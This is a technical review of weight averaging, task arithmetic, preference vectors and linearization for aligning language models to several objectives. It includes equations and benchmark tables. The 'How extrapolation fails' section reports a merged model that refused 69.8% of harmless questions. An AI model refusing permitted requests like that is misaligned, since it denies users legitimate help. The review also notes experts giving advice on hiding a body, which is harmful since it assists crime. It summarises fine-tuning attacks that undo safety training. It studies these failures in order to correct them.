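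Nothing makes two networks trained from scratch put the same function in the same unit, and linear mode connectivity does not hold for them. Researchers have tried to reorder the units of one network to match the other, with what Rame and colleagues call moderate results so far. Starting from a shared pre-trained model avoids the problem because the units already have their functions and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Lee and colleagues list the method's main requirement as every expert having the same architecture and starting weights, so a developer can't average a Llama model fine-tuned for helpfulness with a Qwen model fine-tuned for harmlessness.

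When the experts are close together, it is also possible to say roughly what their average does. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's output for input $x$, and let $\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$. To first order around $\theta_\lambda$,

$$f(x,\theta_1) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\,\nabla f\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_2), \qquad f(x,\theta_2) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) - (1-\lambda)\,\nabla f\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

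Multiplying the first line by $1-\lambda$ and the second by $\lambda$ and adding them cancels the gradient terms:

$$(1-\lambda) f(x,\theta_1) + \lambda f(x,\theta_2) = f(x,\theta_\lambda) + O\big(\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2\big).$$

Averaging the weights of two experts is approximately the same as running both and averaging their predictions. The error shrinks with the square of the distance between their weights, so halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter. If the predictions are log-probabilities, averaging them is equivalent to multi-objective decoding, apart from rescaling.

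Rame and colleagues compared weight interpolation with averaging the networks' predictions in an image-captioning experiment, using rewards that measured word overlap with human captions. Averaging the predictions scored better, but it doubled the compute needed for inference because both networks had to run. This supports treating weight interpolation as a lower-compute approximation to combining the experts' outputs.

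Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and for captioning, and the soups still performed well, even though longer training could have broken the approximation by moving the experts apart.

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, tested connectivity on a more recent model. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with LoRA on one set of maths solutions, using six different losses, then interpolated between pairs of the resulting updates and measured how well each intermediate model predicted the correct answer. Most of the losses produced models with no barrier between them. Two runs that differed only in their random seed were also connected, with a loss only 0.004 higher at the midpoint, even though their updates pointed in quite different directions (a cosine between 0.07 and 0.36, depending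 on the learning rate). Experts therefore don't need to move in similar directions for their average to work.

Nikolich and colleagues also report a barrier between the DPO model and another model, which would be a problem for averaging DPO experts, but the evidence for it is weak. The losses along the line between the two models are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, with the highest at the DPO model itself, whereas a barrier usually means a peak between the two ends. The test also scores the bare answer straight after the question, which penalises a model that has learned to reason at length first. Despite its high loss, the DPO model was the most accurate of the six, with 93.5% on a standard set of school maths problems. Every model in the study learned the same task, so the results don't test experts with conflicting preferences.

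Evidence on larger models is less direct. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the weights of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters move along a nearly straight line during reinforcement learning. This finding concerns individual runs, and averaging the final weights of two runs can still produce a model that performs badly, even if both runs followed straight paths.

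### Tests on language models

Rame and colleagues ran their language experiments on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model already trained to follow instructions. They trained LoRA adapters with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. The five tasks were summarising Reuters news, summarising Reddit posts, answering technical questions from Stack Exchange, writing film reviews, and acting as a helpful assistant. For each task, they trained two experts, one on each of two reward models.

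In every task, the front of the interpolated models was above the straight line between the two experts' scores. It also passed through the point that multi-objective RLHF reached with equal weights. For the two summary tasks, Rame and colleagues trained a whole front with multi-objective RLHF and compared hypervolumes (measured from an ideal point, so lower is better):

| Task | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective RLHF |
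|---|---|---|
| Reuters summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soup was about 8% worse than multi-objective RLHF on Reuters and 1% better on Reddit, and it took two training runs in total instead of one for each weighting. That is a good result for so little training, but it doesn't establish the second hypothesis, because both methods could fall short of the true Pareto front.

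The position of the front is also slightly weaker evidence for the first hypothesis than it looks. Suppose the experts score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model made by averaging their weights equally scores (0.9, 0.3). This point is above the line between the experts, but its second score is below the 0.5 that the hypothesis requires.

How much the two rewards conflicted matters more. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source, which trade off against each other. In the other three tasks, both reward models judged whether the answer was adequate and differed only in architecture and training, so a soup of two such experts combines objectives that conflict little. The same is true of the only run with four experts, in which Rame and colleagues used equal coefficients to average four assistants trained on four reward models of this kind.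 That run shows that an average of four models still works, but only at one setting of the coefficients.

The interpolated models also wrote normal English. For an article about vigilantes in Malawi who killed people they took for vampires, the completeness expert's summary mentioned the killings, the suspected vampires and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy declared. The faithfulness expert wrote "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As $\lambda$ moved from the first expert to the second, the summaries mostly lost detail but stayed grammatical. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, also changed smoothly between the experts' values. These outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long, so they provide little evidence about whether an averaged model stays coherent over several pages.

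To measure efficiency, Rame and colleagues considered users whose weight on the second reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each user gets the best of 11 averages of the two experts ($\lambda$ = 0, 0.1, ..., 1) with rewarded soups, or the best of $M$ separately trained models with multi-objective RLHF. Rewarded soups had the higher average reward until $M$ was much larger than two.

In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) repeated the comparison by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts with three equally weighted rewards. Rewarded soups scored 0.4732 and multi-objective RLHF scored 0.4525, averaged over the three rewards and a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. The researchers chose the soup as the best of seven averages of the models' weights, which may have raised its score. When they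 trained models to generate molecules and DNA sequences, the two methods' average rewards were within about 1% of each other.

They also show how closely the methods are related. Suppose that each expert takes one step of size $\eta$ from the same weights $\theta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of its loss. Averaging the results with $\lambda = \mu$ gives

$$\sum_i \mu_i(\theta - \eta g_i) = \theta - \eta\sum_i \mu_i g_i,$$

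which is exactly one step of multi-objective RLHF. Averaging after every step therefore gives multi-objective RLHF, and averaging once at the end gives rewarded soups. Ghari and colleagues tried a compromise, averaging every 40 steps in a run of 160 and restarting all the experts from the average. It scored 0.4849, the highest of the three. However, it needs the preference weights before training and returns a single model, so it gives up the main advantage of a soup.

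### Personalized Soups

Users often care more about separate features of an answer than about a balance between two scores. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets each user choose whether answers should suit a primary-school pupil or a PhD student, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. These choices give six preferences and eight possible combinations. Jang and colleagues trained one expert for each preference from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that follows instructions, again with PPO and LoRA. For each user, they averaged the weights of the three experts that matched the user's choices. The method never averages opposing experts, such as the concise and informative ones, so it avoids the combinations that conflict most.

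GPT-4 labeled the training data by judging which of two answers better fit a given preference. The reward model also learned from comparisons with neutral answers and with answers that went against the preference, because training only on pairs of good answers had made it less robust. The main baseline was a single model that was trained with reinforcement learning on all eight combinations of preferences and was given the user's three choices in its prompt.

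Judges compared answers to 50 prompts for each of the eight users. An answer gained a point for each of the user's preferences on which it was judged better and lost a point for each on which it was judged worse, and the answer with the higher total won. The table gives each method's average win rate against all the others.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
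| One model trained on all combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Untrained model with the preferences in its prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |

In direct comparisons with the single trained model, Personalized Soups won 53% of the time according to GPT-4 but 44% according to the 24 human judges. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so a model could gain by matching GPT-4's preferences. Both GPT-4 and the human judges put Personalized Soups well ahead of ordinary RLHF. But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answer was better in general, without mentioning the user's preferences, ordinary RLHF came first, and Personalized Soups was about as helpful as the model it started from.

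To test the two methods on new preferences, Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, which raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. They retrained the single model on all 16 but trained only two more experts for the soup. GPT-4 judged the soup better in 59% of comparisons, excluding ties.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the training needed for a soup grows linearly with the number of preferences, while the training needed for a single model grows exponentially. With ten two-way choices, a soup would need 20 experts, while a single model would have to train on 1,024 combinations. The linear claim is right, but the exponential one assumes that the single model must train on every combination. MAESTRO's success on pairs of objectives it had not trained on suggests that this may not be necessary.

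### Where the straight line falls short

Rewarded soups did worse when the rewards had less in common. Rame and colleagues trained an image generator on two measures of beauty, and the soup's front was better than multi-objective RLHF's. When they added a third reward, for images that a filter rated safe for work, multi-objective RLHF did better. The filter was less likely to flag low-quality images, so the third reward conflicted with the other two. Rame and colleagues accept that soups are likely to do badly with fully antagonistic rewards, and their mathematical analysis helps explain why.

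The analysis assumes that each reward is a quadratic function of the weights, which is a reasonable approximation close to a maximum. Expert $i$ is at the maximum of its own reward, and

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \sum_j \eta_i^j\,(\theta^j - \theta_i^j)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the network's weights. The curvature $\eta_i^j$ is how sharply reward $i$ falls as weight $j$ moves away from its best value. Consider two rewards, with preference weight $\mu$ on the second and $1-\mu$ on the first. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best value of each network weight:

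$$\hat\theta^j = (1-\hat\lambda^j)\,\theta_1^j + \hat\lambda^j\,\theta_2^j, \qquad \hat\lambda^j = \frac{\mu\,\eta_2^j}{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1^j + \mu\,\eta_2^j}.$$

Each network weight has its own best coefficient, which puts it closer to the expert whose reward is more sensitive to that weight, but a soup has to use one $\lambda$ for all of them. This does no harm if the two rewards have equal curvature, because every $\hat\lambda^j$ then equals $\mu$ and the best model is exactly on the line between the experts. The best model is also on the line if the second reward is four times as curved as the first in every direction, but with equal preference weights its coefficient is 0.8 rather than $\mu = 0.5$.

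The trouble starts when each reward is sensitive to different weights. Take a model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$R_1 = -(x^2 + 4y^2), \qquad R_2 = -\big(4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big).$$

The first reward depends mostly on $y$ and the second mostly on $x$. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the formula gives 0.8 for $x$ and 0.2 for $y$.

| Model | (x, y) | R₁ | R₂ |
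|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Expert 2 | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Even average of the experts | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Best model for equal preference weights | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The first hypothesis holds at the midpoint, which scores −1.25 on each reward, while the experts average −2.5. It also holds on the rest of the line, where the scores are $-5\lambda^2$ and $-5(1-\lambda)^2$. The second hypothesis fails, because (0.8, 0.2) is better than the midpoint on both rewards. The experts are the only points on the line that are on the Pareto front. Changing both fours to ones makes the curvatures equal, and the best model for any $\mu$ is then $(\mu, \mu)$, which is on the line.

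Any reward that is concave along the line between two experts satisfies the first hypothesis, even if the models on that line are far from the Pareto front. Smooth interpolation between the experts is therefore poor evidence that the interpolated models are optimal.

Rame and colleagues also put a limit on the loss. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures over all the weights, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which each expert beats the other on its own reward (assumed to be the same for both). The best model on the line then falls short of the true optimum by at most

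$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2 + M}\;\Delta.$$

In the example, $M = 4$, $\Delta = 5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, so the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.45. This equals the gap between −1.25 and −0.8, so the example is the worst case for those values. The maximum would be about 0.14 with $M = 2$ and about 0.84 with $M = 10$. Rame and colleagues expect more diverse rewards to have a larger $M$, which fits the result with the safety filter. The loss for a real language model is hard to predict because the calculation would require the curvatures of billions of weights, and the quadratic approximation gets worse as the experts' weights move apart.

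The example also shows that the efficiency comparison can favor multi-objective RLHF when the two rewards differ in curvature. On the soup's line, a user with weight $\mu$ on the second reward gets at best $-5\mu(1-\mu)$, which averages −0.83 over all users. A single run of multi-objective RLHF with equal weights would find (0.8, 0.2) and give every user −0.8, which is better on average than the soup of two experts. Only users who put more than 80% of the weight on one reward would prefer the soup. With equal curvature, the soup does better, averaging −0.33 against −0.5 for the single run.

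A practical remedy is to include the compromise model in the interpolation. In the captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues trained one more model on an equal mixture of the rewards and interpolated between it and each expert, which improved the front. We would expect this from the example, since a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2) stays closer to the true front than the straight line does. Bone Soups, a 2025 method, trains all its experts on mixtures of rewards.

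### One coefficient for every weight and every prompt

Another remedy is to let the coefficients vary. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each weight its own coefficient, based on an estimate of the curvatures, but the curvatures are hard to estimate for a network with billions of weights. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses a small extra network to set the coefficients separately for each layer and adjust them to the text being processed.

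Adjusting $\lambda$ to the text matters because a fixed $\lambda$ is a compromise over prompts as well as over weights. For a user who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally, the helpful expert might be best on a question about cooking and the harmless expert on a question about explosives, but a fixed $\lambda$ gives the same averaged model for both. Kong and colleagues estimate that setting $\lambda = \mu$ loses up to 24.7% of the attainable utility, with the largest loss on a summarisation task. The same choice was close to optimal in Rame and colleagues' captioning experiment, so the loss depends on the task.

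Kong and colleagues' method, which uses varying coefficients, achieved the best hypervolume of the adjustable methods they compared on all three tasks. However, it has to keep every expert's adapter loaded and combine the adapters' outputs at each layer.

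## Adding, subtracting and extrapolating preference vectors

A soup's coefficients sum to one and are never negative, so every model it can produce is somewhere between the experts. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in *Editing models with task arithmetic*, drops both rules. It starts from the shared model $\theta_0$ and adds any multiple of each task vector:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\tau_i = \Big(1 - \sum_i\lambda_i\Big)\theta_0 + \sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i.$$

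Substituting $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ gives the second form. If the coefficients sum to one, $\theta_0$ drops out and the result is the weighted average that rewarded soups uses. If they sum to more than one, the starting model gets a negative weight.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with $\theta_0$ at (0, 0), a helpful expert at (4, 1) and a brief expert at (1, 4):

| Coefficients | Resulting weights | Weight on θ₀ | Effect |
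|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 | Averages the experts |
| (1, 1) | (5, 5) | −1 | Adds both updates at full strength |
| (1.5, 0) | (6, 1.5) | −0.5 | Goes past the helpful expert |
| (−1, 0) | (−4, −1) | 2 | Reverses the helpful update |

The choice between averaging and adding matters more as the number of objectives grows. An even average of four experts applies each update at a quarter of its strength. If the four updates are equally long and orthogonal, the average moves half as far from $\theta_0$ as a single expert did, while the sum moves twice as far. Adding keeps each update at full strength, but it puts the model in a region that no training run visited.

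### Going further along one update

The simplest extrapolation uses a single task vector with a coefficient above one. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a model $\theta_1$ trained with DPO or RLHF and compute $\theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$, which is the formula above with $\lambda = 1 + \alpha$. If the model's alignment is still improving when training ends, a further step in the direction of training should improve it more.

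Extrapolation only works if training stopped short of the best point. Zheng and colleagues think it usually does, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started and the reward signal is noisy. But the room for improvement may be small. For example, if the reward is quadratic along the line and peaks at 1.3 times the trained update, the best $\alpha$ is 0.3, and any $\alpha$ above 0.6 gives a worse model than no extrapolation.

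Zheng and colleagues tested twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, choosing $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5 for each. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. The largest gain in win rate was from 36.1% to 46.2%, but that model gained only about 2.4 points after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. They warn that extrapolation amplifies whatever the model learned in training, including a tendency to write long answers.

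Extrapolation helped most when training had been short. It raised the score of a model trained with DPO on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3% on the length-corrected metric. The model trained on all the data scored 17.3% before extrapolation and 20.2% after.

### Subtracting a model trained on swapped labels

A task vector contains everything that training changed, not just the preference. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) fine-tuned small Llama models to resolve two-option moral dilemmas, for example by always putting honesty above justice. Before fine-tuning, the models mostly picked whichever option came first, so the training also taught them to follow the instructions. Agarwal and Choudhury then subtracted the whole task vector from the starting model, hoping for one that put justice above honesty. They got garbage, apparently because the subtraction also reversed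 the instruction-following.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, isolate the preference by training a second model to have the opposite one:

1. Take a set of labelled pairs for one preference, such as helpfulness, and make a copy with the labels swapped, so that the less helpful answer counts as the better one.
2. Train one model on each version with DPO, starting both from $\theta_0$. This gives $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$.
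3. Subtract to get the preference vector, $\phi = \theta_+ - \theta_-$.
4. Repeat for each preference $k$ and add the scaled vectors to the starting model: $\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k\lambda_k\phi_k$.

Swapping labels requires no new data, but each preference needs two training runs. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) needs only one run, because it subtracts the unaligned starting model from the aligned one. The result is an ordinary task vector, which still includes everything else that training changed.

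The second run lets us cancel the part the two updates share. The updates can be written as $\tau_+ = c + d$ and $\tau_- = c - d$, where $c$ is half their sum and $d$ is half their difference. Subtracting them cancels the shared part $c$ and leaves $2d$, the preference vector. Agarwal and Choudhury used the same idea to repair their failed reversal. They averaged the updates of two models with opposite preferences to estimate the instruction-following part, removed it from the update they wanted to reverse, and subtracted only the remainder. They also added back some of the instruction-following part. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this kept at least 97% of the accuracy of direct training in every case except one pair of values in Hindi, where it kept 85%.

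For DPO with swapped labels, the shared part is smaller. The two runs start with exactly opposite gradients because $s_\theta$ is zero for every answer at $\theta_0$. If $s_\theta$ were linear in the weights, the updates would stay opposite (apart from details such as weight decay), and there would be no shared part to cancel. Liang and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.71 between the two helpfulness updates on LLaMA-3.1-8B and −0.50 on Mistral-7B, where exact opposites would give −1. Assuming the two updates are equally long, the shared part makes up about 14% of each update's squared length on LLaMA and 25% on Mistral.

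Subtraction also makes the step longer. With a cosine of −0.71, $\phi$ is about 1.85 times as long as $\tau_+$, so a coefficient of 1 already takes the model well past the helpful expert. In Liang and colleagues' main test of the subtraction, on LLaMA-3.1-8B, adding only the two positive updates gave scores of 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness, while adding the full preference vectors gave 2.00 and 3.25. Some of that gain could come from the longer step rather than from cancelling the shared part. Scaling up the positive updates to the same length would have separated the two explanations.

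### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Liang and colleagues used LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first fine-tuned each one to follow instructions, then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with about 74,000 training examples and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both coefficients were 1. They compared the method with four others:

- Rewarded soups, with an even average of two experts trained with PPO.
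- Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.
- BFPO, which builds a fixed ranking of the two objectives into the DPO loss.
- DPO-safe-first, which uses the helpfulness label only when both answers are safe.

The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Refusals are for harmless factual questions, and the training times are for eight H100 processors.

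| Method | Helpful / harmless (preference models) | Helpful / harmless (GPT-4o, 1–10) | Refusals | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 2.00 / 3.25 | 6.09 / 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.81 / 5.57 | 5.81 / 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 1.58 / 5.44 | 5.94 / 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 |
| BFPO | 0.74 / −1.59 | 5.42 / 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.72 / −0.45 | 5.60 / 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 |

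Preference vectors beat both DPO baselines on both objectives, according to both graders and on all three base models. They were also more helpful than rewarded soups on every base model, but less harmless, so a user who cares mostly about harmlessness would do better with rewarded soups. Rankings by human volunteers showed the same tradeoff. Preference vectors had a win rate of 77.5% for helpfulness, against 38.4% for rewarded soups, but 52.2% for harmlessness, against 58.6%.

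Liang and colleagues then varied the two coefficients from −1 to 1. The scores changed smoothly in the requested direction, and negative coefficients reversed the preference, which would be useful for qualities that some users want less of, such as verbosity. They also tried coefficients up to 1.5, but performance peaked at about 1.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted little here, though. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.40 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, so adding one also moved the weights partly in the direction of the other. A pair that conflicts more, such as thoroughness and brevity, would be a harder test of the method.

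### Adding more preferences

A new preference needs two more DPO runs, and the existing vectors stay as they are. Liang and colleagues added one vector for psychologically supportive answers and another for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge. These are the scores on LLaMA-3.2-3B:

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
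| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same two and support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The model with all four vectors did better than the starting model on every objective. But the effect of a vector depended on which others were present. Adding the honesty vector to the first two raised helpfulness by 0.88, while adding it after the support vector lowered helpfulness slightly. The support vector made the model less honest than the starting model until the honesty vector offset this.

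Adding preference vectors also doesn't produce a preference that follows logically from the ones added. Agarwal and Choudhury tried to combine "honesty over justice" with "justice over autonomy" to get "honesty over autonomy", but the result was close to random choice, even after an extensive search over the coefficients. The vectors were more than 80° apart, so the two updates had little in common.

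### Post-training extrapolation

Liu (2025), in *PEO*, a technical report on work in progress, combines averaging and extrapolation. The name stands for post-training extrapolation optimization, and the method has three stages. Liu trains a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert with DPO, averages them with coefficients $\lambda_i$ that sum to one, and then adds further multiples $\kappa_i$ of their task vectors:

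$$\theta = \sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i + \sum_i\kappa_i\tau_i = \theta_0 + \sum_i(\lambda_i + \kappa_i)\,\tau_i.$$

The right-hand side shows that the last two stages amount to choosing one coefficient per task vector, which sum to more than one. Liu searched a grid of values and used the reward and cost models that come with BeaverTails, the training dataset, to pick the best. On all four base models, the best setting gave the harmlessness expert a $\lambda$ of 1 and the helpfulness expert a $\lambda$ of 0, so the averaging stage did nothing. For LLaMA-7B, the total coefficients were 1.75 on the harmlessness update and 0.5 on the helpfulness update.

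The table shows average scores on the AlpacaEval prompts for two of the base models. A lower harm score is better.

| Model | LLaMA-7B: helpfulness / harm | Gemma-2B: helpfulness / harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 / −10.16 | 7.86 / −10.04 |
| Helpfulness expert | 3.93 / −11.18 | 7.72 / −10.54 |
| Harmlessness expert | 3.11 / −11.49 | 7.76 / −10.09 |
| Average of the experts | 3.01 / −11.15 | 7.77 / −9.99 |
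| PEO | 13.11 / −12.37 | 11.70 / −11.97 |

These gains are suspiciously large. If the effects of the updates simply added, LLaMA-7B's helpfulness would be 0.30 + 1.75 × 2.81 + 0.5 × 3.63, or about 7.0, but PEO scored 13.1. On Gemma-2B, both experts were slightly less helpful than the starting model, so adding their effects would give a small loss, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Liu explains the gains by saying that extrapolation lets the model escape a local optimum. The extrapolated models may also have features that the reward model scores too highly. Because the same reward and cost models were used to choose the coefficients and score the results, the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

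Liu's examples fit both explanations. When asked how to hide a dead body, both LLaMA-3-8B experts and their average gave practical advice, while the PEO model advised contacting the authorities. Averaging the two experts' answers could not have produced this improvement. The PEO answer was also much longer, which is the side effect that Zheng and colleagues warned about.

### How extrapolation fails

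Extrapolating too far can make a model's text incoherent. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) extrapolated a safety update on LLaMA-2-7B so that later fine-tuning would not undo it. Adding another 1.25 times the whole update made the model less useful and produced broken completions. They avoided this by extrapolating only the six strongest components of the update in each weight matrix, found with a singular value decomposition. The many weaker components therefore seem to cause most of the degradation. After an attacker fine-tuned the resulting model on harmful examples, harmful requests succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 63% without extrapolation.

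A smaller overshoot can be easy to miss, because the main score stays about the same while another skill gets worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports such a case on Qwen2-7B, using a related method that sets the strength of alignment at inference time. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 left the quality of the first reply in a conversation almost unchanged (8.56 and 8.51 out of 10). The score for the second reply, which a test with only single questions would not measure, fell from 7.39 to 7.06, below the 7.20 of the model before alignment.

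Excessive refusal was the most misleading failure because the preference models gave it high scores. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors from PPO runs instead of DPO runs, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for harmlessness, higher than rewarded soups on both. But the model refused 69.8% of harmless factual questions, while the DPO version refused 10.1%.

The PPO preference vectors also varied widely across random seeds. The updates towards helpfulness had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with each other, and the updates away from it averaged 0.87. The preference vectors, which are the differences between these two kinds of update, averaged only 0.26, because subtraction cancelled most of what the updates had in common across seeds. With DPO, the preference vectors averaged 0.999, so a developer who uses it can expect nearly the same vector from every run.

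## Linearizing the model so that updates add

Task arithmetic adds weight updates so that their effects on behaviour will add too. In an ordinary network the effects add only approximately, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. For example, in a toy network whose output is the product of two weights, both starting at 1, raising either weight to 1.5 raises the output to 1.5. Raising both gives 2.25, whereas adding the two separate gains of 0.5 would give 2. The extra 0.25 comes from an interaction between the updates, and such interactions grow as the updates get larger.

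Linearization replaces the network with a model whose output is a linear function of its weights, so the effects of separate updates on the output add. The linearized model is slower than the original and somewhat less accurate on each separate task.

### The first-order model and how to compute it

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output for input $x$. The linearized model keeps the first two terms of its Taylor expansion around the starting weights:

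$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\Delta\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta.$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight, taken at $\theta_0$. It stays fixed during fine-tuning, and only $\Delta\theta$ changes. The model is still as nonlinear as ever in its input, since computing $f(x;\theta_0)$ and $J(x)$ involves the whole network. Substituting several scaled task vectors gives

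$$f_{\text{lin}}\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i\Big) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_i\lambda_i\,J(x)\tau_i,$$

which is exact for any coefficients, including negative ones and ones above 1. In the toy network both derivatives are 1 at the start, so the linearized model gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Nobody could store the Jacobian of a language model. With 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would have 350 trillion entries for each position in the text. But the formula needs only the product $J(x)\Delta\theta$, which has one entry per output. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes this Jacobian–vector product by carrying two quantities through the network together: each layer's ordinary activations $a$, and the rate $\dot a$ at which they would change if the weights started moving in the direction $\Delta\theta$. For a layer that computes $h = Wa$, the product rule gives

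$$\dot h = \Delta W\,a + W\dot a.$$

The term $\Delta W\,a$ is the effect of changing this layer, and $W\dot a$ passes on the effect of changing earlier layers. At the last layer, the activations are $f(x;\theta_0)$ and their rate of change is $J(x)\Delta\theta$, so adding them gives the linearized output.

Standard software does all this in a few lines of code. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) estimates that a linearized model takes two to three times as long to run as the original, and that training it takes about twice the compute and memory. The slowdown is permanent because the operator has to run the Jacobian–vector product for every token. Loading the same weights into the ordinary network would bring back the interactions between updates. The slowdown doesn't grow with the number of objectives, since the operator adds up the scaled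 task vectors beforehand and runs a single product, whereas mixing experts at decoding time requires one model per objective.

### The neural tangent kernel

Training a linearized model is equivalent to a kernel method, an older technique that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. For a model with one output, gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of that output on training inputs $x_\nu$, so the final update is a weighted sum of those gradients. Inserting it into the formula gives

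$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_\nu \beta_\nu\,k(x_\nu,x), \qquad k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0),$$

where training determines the numbers $\beta_\nu$. The function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It counts two inputs as similar if the same weight changes would affect the output on both. Theorists introduced it in 2018 to study very wide networks, for which the first-order approximation becomes exact in the limit and stays exact throughout training.

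The kernel depends only on $\theta_0$, so fine-tuning in the tangent space can reweight the features the starting model already has but can't create better ones. This is why the linearized model has less capacity than the original. The formula also shows that a training example from one task changes the prediction for an input from another only if the kernel between them is not zero.

### Weight disentanglement in image classifiers

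Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found evidence against an explanation for the success of task arithmetic that was popular before 2023, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network already behaves like its linearized version. They fine-tuned image encoders of three sizes from CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to text, on eight classification tasks, including car models, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits. When they put the resulting task vectors into the linearized model, accuracy fell sharply. It would have stayed about the same if the explanation were right.

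They proposed weight disentanglement as the property that makes task arithmetic work. Suppose task $t$ has the set of inputs $D_t$, and the sets don't overlap. A network is weight-disentangled if

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\lambda_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{for } x \text{ in } D_t,\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{for } x \text{ in none of the sets.}\end{cases}$$

The car vector should change the model's answers only for pictures of cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far a network falls short of this by counting how often the predicted label changed when they added a second task's vector. For ordinary CLIP models, the label rarely changed near $\theta_0$ but changed more often when both coefficients exceeded 1. The linearized models stayed disentangled over a wider range, which suggested training them directly instead of linearizing after training.

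The table shows results for the smallest and largest encoders. "Sum" is the average accuracy after adding all eight task vectors, and "kept" is that accuracy as a share of the accuracy of separate models. "Forgotten" is the accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector, so lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Small: sum | Small: kept | Small: forgotten | Large: sum | Large: kept | Large: forgotten |
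|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | – | 48.4 | 64.4 | – | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearized afterwards | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning of the linearized model | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

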